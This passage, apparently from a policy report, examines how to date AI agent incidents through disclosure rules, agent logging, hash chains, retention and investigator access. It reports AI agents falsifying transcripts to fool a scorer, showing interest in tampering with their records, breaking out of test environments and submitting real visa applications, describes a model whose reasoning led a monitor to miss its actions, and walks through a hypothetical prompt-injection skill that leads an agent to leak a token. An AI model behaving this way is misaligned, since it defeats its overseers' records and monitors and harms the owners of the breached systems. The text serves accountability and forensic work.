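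Companies that fear such judgements may report every alert. A fixed schedule for searching old runs might be better than arguing afterwards about whether a company was diligent. A developer that had to search every month could not plausibly take four months to find a visa application unless its searches missed it. The disclosure deadline would still run from actual discovery, so the developer would not be penalised for incidents that a proper search had missed.

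#### Early notice followed by updates

Disclosure rules usually deal with endless investigation by requiring less information at first. NIS2's 24-hour warning need only state, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The 72-hour notice adds a first assessment of severity, and the final report covers root causes. The GDPR lets organisations supply information in phases, and Article 73 of the AI Act allows an incomplete initial report. Under the code of practice, a developer sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

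If OpenAI had followed NIS2's timetable in Australia, counting from 12 August, it would have sent a warning by 13 August, a fuller notice by 15 August and a final report by 15 September. Services Australia would have received the warning four weeks before it received the email. The warning might have been only a paragraph, but an agency needs little more than that to take a vulnerable service offline or start checking its logs.

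An awareness rule could also directly limit how long the investigation takes. Australia's privacy law gives an organisation that suspects a serious breach of personal information 30 days to assess it. That limit probably wouldn't have applied to the Medicare incident, since OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed personal records. It also would have done little to speed up the email, which OpenAI sent 29 days after the latest date it could have documented the incident. The limit needs to be shorter if the recipient has a weakness to repair.

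Early reports are more often wrong than later ones. On Day 47 the odd traffic might come from a new backup program, and a company that reported every such anomaly would send regulators many false alarms. Officials who receive hundreds of them may overlook the report of a real incident. Even that report can get details wrong. Anthropic published three different estimates of how long its model's malicious package had been available.

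An error can do more harm when the report is public. An SEC filing can move a company's share price, and an intruder can learn from it that the company has noticed the intrusion. After the SEC's rule took effect, several companies used Item 1.05 for incidents they hadn't yet judged material. In May 2024 a senior SEC official asked companies to announce such incidents under a different heading, because investors might otherwise assume that every Item 1.05 filing described a serious loss. A confidential warning to the affected organisation carries much less of this risk, so it is reasonable to require one sooner than a public statement.

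A warning also has to reach somebody who can act on it. OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for the public, longer than NIS2's early-warning period. Developers can reduce this delay by phoning the agency's security team, and governments can help by publishing a single contact that someone monitors day and night.

Staged reporting may also discourage candour. Hoefer warns that a frank report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. Under an awareness rule, the first report is often the best evidence of whether the company met its deadline, so its lawyers have a reason to be vague about when it discovered the incident. CIRCIA reduces that pressure by keeping reports filed under it out of evidence in court. It doesn't protect the underlying logs and emails, so a plaintiff could still use those to prove the date of discovery.

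## Whether the records can support an early date: agent logging and its limits

A company can use its logs to prove when an incident began or when it discovered the incident only if it still has them. An investigator may want to date an incident from the first compromise or the decisive step, but if the evidence of both is gone, the first damage is the earliest date anyone can defend. So people need to know which records exist before they argue about which rule to apply.

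Evidence of an early stage can be missing because nobody recorded it or somebody deleted it. Records that survive can also be wrong.

### What a trace has to contain

Investigators need different information for each stage of an incident, and the table lists it for the hypothetical case. *Hash* is another name for a digest, or file fingerprint.

| Information | What it helps to date | What goes wrong without it |
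|---|---|---|
| Version and hash of everything installed | First compromise | Nobody can tell whether the hostile text arrived on Day 0 or in a later update |
| Source of every instruction the agent read | First compromise and decisive step | The agent seems to have acted on its own initiative |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | Decisive step and first damage | The log shows a web request on Day 12 but not that it carried a token |
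| Identity and permissions used | First damage | The thief's login on Day 40 looks like the developer's |
| Memory writes | First compromise, in memory poisoning | The poisoning has no date |
| Synchronised time | The order of all the stages | An effect can appear to come before its cause |

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a log can't answer a question that depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, however many events the log records. The paper calls such a question "undecidable", which doesn't mean that the answer is no. Its example is a log that records an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back.

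Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, imagines a firm whose policy requires a person to approve certain emails before its agent sends them. No surviving record shows an approval for one of these emails, but the firm lost an hour of the approval server's log while moving its storage. Zhao argues that an auditor should not report a violation, because somebody may have approved the email during that hour. By the same reasoning, a missing installation record doesn't show that the agent installed nothing.

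#### A sample entry

A good entry for Day 12 of the hypothetical case might look like this, if Day 0 was 1 March 2026:

```
entry:          4182
time:           13 March 2026, 14:06:22 UTC (clock checked to within 1 second)
agent:          code-agent 3.2
acting as:      developer "lee"
permissions:    read files, read saved credentials, send web requests
tool:           web request
arguments:      destination stats.example.net; hash of content 7c1e...a9
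result:         accepted
text read:      request from lee, 13 March, 14:02 UTC
                skill "report-helper" 1.4, hash e03b...5d,
                installed 1 March, 09:15 UTC
memory writes:  none
previous hash:  51fa...c2
this hash:      b86d...17
```

This entry connects Day 12 to Day 0 because it records the skill's hash and installation time. If the installation record has the same hash, the hostile text was there from the start. If the hash is different, an update changed the skill in between, and the first compromise may be later than Day 0.

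The entry lists the texts the agent had read but can't show which of them led to the web request. An investigator would have to read both texts to see which one mentions the destination. The entry stores only a hash of the content the agent sent, so that the log doesn't become another place to steal the token from. If the agent sent only the token, the company can hash each of its tokens and look for a match.

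### What existing proposals would record

Ezell and colleagues ask for three groups of information. Activity logs hold the inputs and outputs of the model and its surrounding software components, with reasoning text and timestamps. System documentation includes the exact versions in use and a log of changes between them. Tool information covers what the agent tried to do with each tool, how it got access, and the state of the tool before and after.

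The last item is useful for delayed harm. An agent's log of a browsing session may not show that somebody accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session, even though that acceptance still affects what happens. Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include only redacted or non-sensitive parts of the activity logs, and that developers keep the complete logs in case an investigator asks for them.

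OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, standardises how programs report their activity. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields for AI models and tools. A *span* is a record of one operation, with its start and end times. For a tool call, the conventions recommend recording the tool's name and an identifier for the call. Recording the arguments and results is optional, and software should not record the model's instructions, inputs or outputs unless a developer turns this on. With the default settings, the tool-call span for Day 12 would show that the agent made a web request at 14:06, but not the request's destination or the text of the skill.

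This default is reasonable because the content is often large and sensitive, and storing it can be expensive or conflict with regulation. For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a problem, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the span.

| Information | Ezell and colleagues | OpenTelemetry, default | OpenTelemetry, everything switched on |
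|---|---|---|---|
| Installed version and hash | Version | No field for it | No field for it |
| Source of instructions | Complete inputs | No | Complete inputs, labelled by role |
| Tool calls | With arguments and results | Name and identifier | With arguments and results |
| Identity and permissions | Yes | No field for it in tool calls | No field for it in tool calls |
| Memory writes | Only if a logged component makes them | No separate record | No separate record |
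| Time | Timestamps | Start and end | Start and end |

The conventions are still in development and may fill these gaps. In May, the database company Greptime (2026) found no public timeline for declaring them stable. Developers now maintain them in a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*.

#### The EU's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that provide and deploy such systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, requires otherwise.

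These duties don't apply yet. According to Zhao, an amending law of July 2026 set them to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The coding agent in the hypothetical case would probably never fall under them, because writing software is not a high-risk use in itself.

Article 12 also leaves open most of what the logs must contain. It lists specific fields, such as the start and end time of each use, only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Zhao points out that it doesn't settle which records would prove a particular claim about an agent. Technical standards could supply the detail, but in September 2026 an international standard on AI logging was still at the final-draft stage and a European one was awaiting approval.

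A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, lists seven minimum items for an agent's audit log. Zhao notes that these items include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. A company could therefore follow the draft and still be unable to find out where its token went.

### How a hash chain works

All of these proposals are about what goes into a log. A *tamper-evident log* addresses whether somebody has changed it since. The usual method is a hash chain, and *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, uses a typical one:

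1. The log begins with a fixed starting value.
2. For each new entry, the software takes the previous entry's hash, the new entry's number and its contents, and calculates a hash of all three together.
3. It stores this hash with the entry and uses it in calculating the next one.
4. To check the log, somebody repeats the calculation from the beginning. The first result that differs from the stored hash shows where the chain breaks.

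Suppose, as a simplified example, that each entry has a two-digit code. Its hash is the last two digits of three times the previous hash plus the code, with a starting value of 0. Somebody later changes the second entry's code from 35 to 36.

| Entry | Original code | Stored hash | Code after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent installs the skill | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Agent sends the token | 35 | 71 | 36 | 72 |
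| Agent finishes the task | 48 | 61 | 48 | 64 |

Changing the second entry also changes the third hash, even though the third entry is unchanged. With two-digit hashes, a forger could quickly find a different entry that gives 71. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, so such a search is hopeless.

A forger who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every hash from that entry onward, so that the new chain passes the check. Operators can guard against this by regularly copying the latest hash to a place the forger can't alter, such as write-once storage.

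That outside copy also makes a hash chain useful for dating. If the company deposits the latest hash with another organisation on Day 1, it can later prove that the entry for the installation existed by then. Without the deposit, someone could have written the entire chain just before giving it to an investigator.

Nian and colleagues rank logs in four levels: no protection, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained, and digitally signed. A signature lets an outsider check a log without relying on the system that produced it.

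### Why a valid chain can contain false entries

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, including mistakes and deliberate falsehoods. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on aider, a *harness* (the program that runs an agent, calls tools on the model's behalf and usually writes the trace). They added a hash chain to aider and made it write false records in 28 runs, leaving out the model's reply in half of them and adding a sentence the model had never produced in the other half. The chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

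Dates are just as vulnerable. If the machine's clock is a week slow, the log dates a Day 12 leak to Day 5, and the chain then protects the wrong date.

Records can be incomplete even when nobody means to deceive. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. When the model requested several tool calls at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model again, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs in one set. Across all the harnesses tested, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. If a missing reply contained the agent's first attempt at something harmful, an investigator working from the trace would place the decisive step too late.

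Careful reading does not reliably distinguish altered records from originals. In one test, researchers altered one place in each of 115 records. One AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals, and another flagged 85% and 42%. Human readers, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% and 10%.

#### A second record

The comparison worked much better with a second record that the harness had not written. Dai and colleagues logged the messages between the harness and the model from outside, then counted anything missing from the harness's record as an omission and anything found only there as an invention. In one test, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

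In a related result, Zhao proves that an auditor who sees only records written by the company running the agent can never establish from them that every action was allowed. If the agent took a forbidden action and nobody recorded it, the records would look the same as if it had not. A single reliable entry, however, is enough to prove that the agent took a forbidden action.

A reliable log entry can prove that the compromise had happened by a certain day, but an agent's own log can't prove that nothing happened earlier. An investigator who wants to rule out an earlier start needs a record from another system. In the hypothetical case, the download on Day 0 may appear in the skill registry's logs, the web request on Day 12 in the logs of the company's network equipment, and the theft on Day 40 in the database's logs. In the Mythos 5 incident, PyPI's public log supplied the date that Anthropic's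 accounts left out.

### How long the records last

A search can go back only as many days as the company keeps its logs. If staff in the hypothetical case search on Day 47 and the logs are kept for 30 days, they can see back to Day 17. The records of the installation and the leak are already gone, so the harm appears to start with the theft on Day 40.

| Logs kept for | Earliest day visible on Day 47 | What the logs still show | Apparent start |
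|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Day 46 | Only the odd traffic | Day 47 |
| 30 days | Day 17 | The theft | Day 40 |
| 45 days | Day 2 | The leak and the theft | Day 12 |
| 90 days | Before Day 0 | Everything | Day 0 |

The incident is the same in each of these rows. A company that shortens its retention period therefore makes its incidents appear to start later, whether or not it intends to.

Delay has the same effect. If logs are kept for ten days, a search on Day 47 goes back to Day 37 and would find the theft. If staff wait until they have confirmed the loss on Day 52, the logs go back only to Day 42, and the record of the theft is gone too. Staff should therefore copy the logs before interpreting them.

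#### Retention periods in practice

All of these periods except the 45 days exist in practice. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw deletes runtime logs after 24 hours, and Mandiant describes 90 days as common for organisations' logs. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. The longer period would help in the hypothetical case only if Anthropic's systems had flagged the leak around the time it happened. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Vendors can change such terms, so a company needs to check its own contract.

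Keeping traces for only thirty days would have been too short for at least two of the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed from its security tests. The traces of the first Opus 4.7 attack and the attack by an early version of Opus 4.6 would have been deleted. The Mythos 5 trace would still have been available, and the internal research model's trace might have been too, if that run took place late in June.

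Even the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs would have been too short for the Opus 4.6 attack. The attack took place in January 2026, so a company that kept its logs for exactly six months would have deleted all the logs from the attack by the end of July, before Anthropic found the incident in August.

#### What survives outside the logs

If the logs are lost, the skill's files and old backups may still show when it was installed. The decisive step is harder to recover, because an agent can read a file and send a message without changing anything on the disk. If the trace and the network logs are gone, there may be no evidence of that step. An engineer who wants to date the harm from the agent's own action therefore needs the trace to be kept longer than an investigator who wants only the installation date.

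### Falsified and overlooked transcripts in 2026

The two largest investigations of agents' traces so far both ran into trouble with the records, although in different ways.

#### OpenAI's transcripts

METR found clear evidence that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face attack, or about 7%. It expects the real number to be somewhat higher, because its automated search missed several cases that it later found by other means. The agents were trying to fool the program they thought would score their work and, in the cases METR saw, were not trying to hide anything from human investigators.

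All the false entries METR found were small tests and easy to spot. METR saw no case in which an agent had erased earlier entries, but it could not rule out subtler changes. The main July dates are still reliable because OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own logs support them. An investigator with only transcripts like these would have less reason for confidence, particularly about a single action that the decisive step depends on.

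Ordinary gaps affected far more transcripts. Most were missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because the container had restarted, and some ended early. METR measured the loss by taking 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searching the transcripts for the actions that produced them. It concluded that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

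This comparison used two separate records, much as Dai and colleagues recommend. The second record, the message board, also had a weakness, because agents had gained administrator access to the systems it ran on by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the board in any way that mattered, but can't rule it out.

#### Anthropic's search

By contrast, Anthropic had an intact record of the January attack, but its first search didn't cover it. In July it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic had used an AI agent to help find these transcripts, but missed a set from other tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, and found the January incident in it.

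Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. A Claude model reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

That result is reassuring about serious break-ins, but it did not list every harmful action. Later in September, after publishing it, Anthropic discovered that a model had been submitting real visa applications since May. The applications were much less serious than break-ins, so they don't contradict the result, but they show why a statement such as "we found no earlier incident" should say which records the company searched and what it was looking for.

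An automated search can also miss harmful actions if it relies on the agent's own account of them. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning text, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Investigators need the reasoning text to see when an agent settled on a plan, but a search for harmful actions may work better without it.

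### Cost, privacy and security

If longer and fuller logs make early dates possible, one might ask why companies don't simply keep everything. There are serious reasons not to.

#### Cost

Complete traces take up a lot of space, and reading them can cost more than storing them. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credits on roughly 1,300 transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says almost no other developer could carry out Anthropic's search.

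Protecting a log against tampering adds little delay. Nian and colleagues tested a system that checked each action in advance and kept tamper-evident records, and found that it typically added 8.3 milliseconds per action.

A company needs much less storage if it keeps different parts of the trace for different periods, which is called tiered retention. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, with full content averaging 100 kilobytes an action and a short entry, like the one for Day 12, taking one kilobyte. Keeping all the content for a year needs about 36.5 gigabytes. Keeping the content for 30 days and the short entries for a year needs about 3.4 gigabytes, less than a tenth as much.

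The short entries would be enough to date the hypothetical case. On Day 47, staff would no longer have the text the agent read on Day 12, but they could see that the agent sent something to an unfamiliar address after reading a particular skill. They could then use the hash to check whether the copy of the skill on disk is the one the agent read.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation becomes necessary. They would also allow longer periods for riskier work, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. The second suggestion suits delayed harm better because an extension has to begin before the logs expire, and in the hypothetical case nobody has a reason to ask for one until 35 days after the leak.

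#### Privacy

An agent's trace can contain private messages, medical questions and anything else people ask the agent to handle. Data protection law generally forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary, but the possible need to date an incident could justify keeping almost anything.

*aiAuthZ* partly solves this problem by encrypting the sensitive content of each log entry and erasing it when the retention period ends, while keeping the entry itself. The hash chain covers a digest of the content instead of the encrypted content, so the chain can still be verified after the erasure. A company could then prove that the agent made a particular decision at a particular time without keeping what the user wrote.

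The digest can reveal the content in a few cases. If the content was only a phone number, somebody could calculate the digest of every possible number and find the match. Adding a secret random value to the content before calculating the digest prevents this, as long as the company keeps that value secret or deletes it along with the content.

#### Security

Logs also attract thieves because a complete trace may contain passwords, access tokens and source code. A company that keeps traces for two years could accumulate many of these secrets in one place. In the hypothetical case, a log that recorded the full web request on Day 12 would contain the stolen token, and anyone who broke into the log before the company revoked the token could use it too.

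Recording a hash in place of each secret removes the most dangerous material. For the rest, the company can use sealed storage, where the agent's software can add entries but can't read, change or delete them. The company encrypts the contents and keeps the key on a separate system, which staff use only to investigate an incident. Zhao recommends that a second record hold only the fields needed to decide the question, with limits on who can access it and how long the company keeps it.

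Sealed storage would also have been a sensible precaution in OpenAI's tests. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts it examined had shown a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. Where agents may want to change their own records, investigators need a copy that the agents can't reach, even with administrator access to the machines they work on.

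## Who holds the evidence and who answers for each stage

Even if agents can't access a log, it belongs to the company that ran them, and that company may be to blame. The company decides who reads the log and how far back they can look. This can affect the date even if the company is honest, because an outsider who receives only July's records can't discover that the harm began in May.

### Which dates an outsider can establish

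Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, sort investigations by what the investigator can access. An investigator with *white-box* access has the model's weights and training data, as its developer usually does. *Grey-box* access covers the records of a deployment, such as logs, prompts and tool calls, and is typical of a company that uses somebody else's model. An investigator with *black-box* access sees only the system's inputs and outputs, and regulators who arrive after the event often start with this level of access.

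Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical financial firm whose agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product for several weeks and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider traces the steering to poisoned examples in its fine-tuning data. The firm can show that a suspect document in its files doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, but it can't inspect the model. The regulator can show that the bad advice was systematic, but not whether the cause lay in the model or in what it read. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate the three findings as high, medium and low confidence.

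The firm would probably date this incident from the first bad advice, but the first compromise came earlier, when somebody poisoned the data. Only the provider has the records to show this, and it also has the most to lose from the earlier date.

The next table applies the same idea to the malicious skill in the earlier hypothetical case.

| Onset date | Model developer | Company running the agent | Outsider with neither's records |
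|---|---|---|---|
| First compromise (Day 0) | Only that it happened by Day 12, if it kept the text the agent read | Yes, from the installation record | Only that it came after the registry published the skill |
| Decisive step (Day 12) | Yes, if it kept the agent's inputs and outputs | Yes, from the trace | No |
| First damage (Day 40) | No, because the thief didn't go through the agent | Yes, from the database log | Only a latest date, such as when the records appear for sale |
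| Awareness (Days 47 to 52) | Only its own | Yes, from alerts and staff messages | Only the date of the company's notice |

The company can date more of this incident than the developer can, although the developer knows far more about the model. Access to the weights matters most when the cause may lie in training. For instance, deployment logs can't show whether what OpenAI's research model learned in training led to the July attack.

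Dehghantanha and Homayoun also observe that the evidence that disappears fastest tends to be available only to someone who was already recording it. The text in an agent's context window is usually lost when the request ends unless the company logged it. Weights and training data last much longer, but they stay with the developer. The customers in the hypothetical case have no direct access to either kind of evidence.

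A developer can also change the model before anyone investigates. If it released an update on Day 30, a regulator who repeated the Day 12 task on Day 60 would be testing a different model, and that model's refusal would prove little about what happened on Day 12. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want *model version attestation*, a verifiable, timestamped record of which model version, settings and retrieved text produced a given behaviour. They acknowledge that nobody has evaluated their framework across a set of real investigations.

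### The terms of METR's work at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation shows what an outsider can learn when the company being investigated sets the terms. METR reached its agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. The investigators, including one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, the last ending on 16 August.

| Term | Arrangement | Effect on dating |
|---|---|---|
| Period | OpenAI set it as 26 June to 13 July | METR could not test an earlier start |
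| Questions | Seven, including one that OpenAI requested | None covered how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI investigated |
| Data | OpenAI supplied it, and METR could ask for more | METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself |
| Model | METR could not run the research model | It could not rerun most of the agents to test a decisive step |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information, but not the outline of the scope and terms | Some context about the research model's training is missing |
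| Payment | None, apart from free use of OpenAI's models | METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse the transcripts |

OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't run the research model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

For its first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss agents that helped build the message board but left few traces of the attack. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited it back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen because they mentioned the board.

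The larger set allowed METR to correct at least one basic misunderstanding. METR had thought "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage of some group project. On the third visit it learned that this was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to hundreds of others. An investigation that ended after the first visit would have missed one of the main organisers.

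#### Whether the investigation was independent

There is a good case that METR's work was not independent of OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the evidence and could remove details from the published report. It also commented on drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR admits that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies. It knew that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and says this influenced its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction.

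METR replies that it stands by its substantive claims. It took no fee, and it says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except what the report marks. METR found OpenAI forthcoming and thinks the exercise set a strong precedent.

That defence is convincing for the questions METR answered, particularly how the agents reasoned and worked together in July. METR's investigators read unredacted transcripts and published the limits of their evidence in unusual detail. But OpenAI had set the period under review before they arrived, so their findings can't support OpenAI's start date over an earlier one. METR also couldn't assess when OpenAI should have recognised the problem, because the company's own investigation was outside the review's scope.

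### Demands for the records

On 10 August, Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, led other members of Congress in requesting information from Anthropic. On 2 September he called the company's reply insufficient, partly because Anthropic had not released its logs. He asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner Irregular had noticed anomalies before 23 July, such as unexpected outbound traffic. If so, Anthropic's awareness date could be earlier than the one it gives. He also asked whether anyone had collected network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. Such logs would provide a check on the transcripts.

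Casar also asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents it had disclosed were the only ones. It could not truthfully have done so after August, when preparations for METR's review of Anthropic's incidents turned up the January attack and moved the earliest known date back from April. The attack came to light because the company was collecting records from beyond the incidents it had disclosed. METR's window at OpenAI did not allow for a similar discovery.

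State attorneys general can issue subpoenas, whereas a letter from a member of Congress doesn't compel a company to produce anything. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 attorneys general directed OpenAI in early August to keep everything related to the July intrusion. Preservation has to come first because routine deletion at the end of a retention period could otherwise erase the evidence during the argument over who may see it.

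The Alabama Attorney General then issued *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), which contains 16 requests, several of which match the candidate onset dates. One is for all materials on how OpenAI discovered or became aware of the intrusion. Another is for enough documents to establish every loss that resulted. A third covers any other unauthorised access by OpenAI's models, with no date limit, so it extends well beyond the period METR studied. If a relevant document no longer exists, OpenAI must state who destroyed it, when and why. An investigator could then tell a routine deletion from one made after the company knew about the attack.

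OpenAI answered that it would share a technical report with the authorities and publish its findings, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The report it published on 26 August is much more detailed than most companies' accounts of a breach, but OpenAI chose what to include.

California served its own subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and announced it the next day (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November. The complaint, quoted in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), alleges that OpenAI had produced "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The state also accuses the company of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents"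 it knew about.

These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the basis of the suit. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's response that the complaint singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. That response doesn't settle whether OpenAI handed over enough, though it may be a fair objection about who gets sued. If the case continues, a judge could order the company to produce records from before the dates it chose for METR.

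### Proposals for independent investigation

Shortly before its work at OpenAI began, METR set out what a fuller investigation would need. The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* reports that METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions at four large developers.

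Investigators would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models involved and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, METR got most of the relevant transcripts and spoke with nine researchers. It could not run the main model, and its investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

METR also suggests removing parts of the training data and seeing how the resulting model behaves. In the OpenAI case, researchers could train a comparable model without the message-board episodes. If that model rarely tried to break out, the argument for tracing the July attack to training would be much stronger. The experiment could be very expensive, and training data may contain trade secrets or personal information, so developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. METR accepts that a full investigation might take weeks or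 months and suggests narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

A voluntary investigation depends on an invitation, but a standing accident board wouldn't need one if the law let it demand evidence. The United States had a partial model in the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts set up in 2022 without subpoena power. The board examined a 2023 intrusion in which hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read government email. It reported in 2024 that Microsoft had claimed to know the likely cause when it did not, and had corrected the claim only after the board questioned it repeatedly. The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

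The Microsoft case suggests that persistent outsiders with no legal powers can get a company to correct its account of how an intrusion began. But Microsoft cooperated with that review, and a board for AI incidents would need subpoena power for companies that don't cooperate.

### Who could have acted, and when

Several parties could have prevented the theft in the hypothetical case, and each would hold different evidence.

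| Party | When it could have prevented the theft | Records it is likely to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Skill's author | Before Day 0, by leaving out the hidden instruction | Drafts and account history |
| Registry | Before Day 0, by rejecting the skill, or up to Day 40, by warning people who had installed it | Uploads and downloads |
| Company running the agent | Before Day 0, by restricting the agent's permissions, or up to Day 40, by revoking the token | The trace, database logs and staff messages |
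| Model developer | Before Day 0, by training the model to resist such instructions, or on Day 12, by blocking the action | The model, its training data and, for a while, inputs and outputs |
| Attacker | Up to Day 40, by not using the token | Its own machines, which investigators may never find |

If the skill's author planted the instruction deliberately, they are the easiest party to blame after the thief, and may also be the thief. US law makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorisation. A prosecutor could plausibly apply that law to obtaining the token on Day 12, without waiting for the loss of customer records on Day 40. If somebody hijacked the author's account to add the instruction, the author would be another victim, but might still share some responsibility if they were careless.

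**The registry.** In the EU, the Digital Services Act generally protects a hosting service from liability for illegal content until the service knows about it. The service must then quickly remove the content or block access to it. The act imposes no general duty to monitor what users upload. The date that matters for the registry may therefore be the day somebody reported the skill, which needn't match any of the four onset dates. If a report arrived on Day 20, taking the skill down would have protected new users but left the stolen token working. Only a warning to existing users could still have saved the records, and the liability rule doesn't cover warnings.

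**The company running the agent** had the most opportunities to act, including four weeks in which revoking the token would have been enough. The GDPR requires it to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk, so its duty began before the agent installed anything. The foreseeability argument in Law360 also makes it harder to excuse running an agent with broad permissions and no monitoring.

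The EU's AI Act would add a duty to share information if the agent were a high-risk system, which a coding agent probably isn't. Dehghantanha and Homayoun explain that a company using a high-risk system must tell the provider and the authorities when it identifies a serious incident. If it can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty. These requirements would reduce the risk that a developer never learns its model was involved.

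The model developer's duty is the least settled. California's suit against OpenAI relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law. Johnson quotes the state's argument that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. On that argument, the company's fault would begin with its decision to run the tests, before any agent misbehaved.

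The argument fits the hypothetical case poorly because OpenAI both built the models and ran the agents, whereas here another company chose the agent's permissions and accepted the skill. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market from 9 December 2026, may not help the customers much either. They allow claims for destroyed or corrupted personal data, but the thief only copied the records.

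The thief is clearly guilty but may never be identified, and a victim can't collect compensation from an unknown person. Customers are therefore likely to pursue the company, which may try to recover some of the cost from the other parties involved.

The choice of onset date can affect that argument. Day 0 draws attention to the skill's author and the registry, Day 12 to the model developer, and Day 40 to the thief. The company has a reason not to dwell on the period from Day 12 to Day 40, when it could have revoked the token, and it holds most of the evidence about that period. The registry's download log could independently confirm Day 0, and the developer's copy of the Day 12 exchange could independently confirm the decisive step. But if the developer deletes such data after 30 days, that copy will be gone on Day 42, five days before anyone notices the odd traffic.

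## What each date implies for oversight

The onset date the parties settle on also suggests where a check could have prevented the loss. If the harm began with the installation, the company needed to inspect what it was installing. If it began when the agent sent the token, someone needed to review that action before it happened. The table gives a control for each stage of the hypothetical case.

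| Stage | Control | When it would have acted | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Review of the skill, and a fixed version | Day 0 | Slower installation and later security fixes |
| Instruction-following | Approval for actions outside the task | Day 12 | Interruptions, and approval by habit |
| Between leak and use | Tokens that expire quickly | Day 13, with a 24-hour token | Interrupted jobs, but no false alarms |
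| After detection | Saved records and authority to stop the agent | Day 47 | Lost work if the alarm is false |

### Controls at each stage

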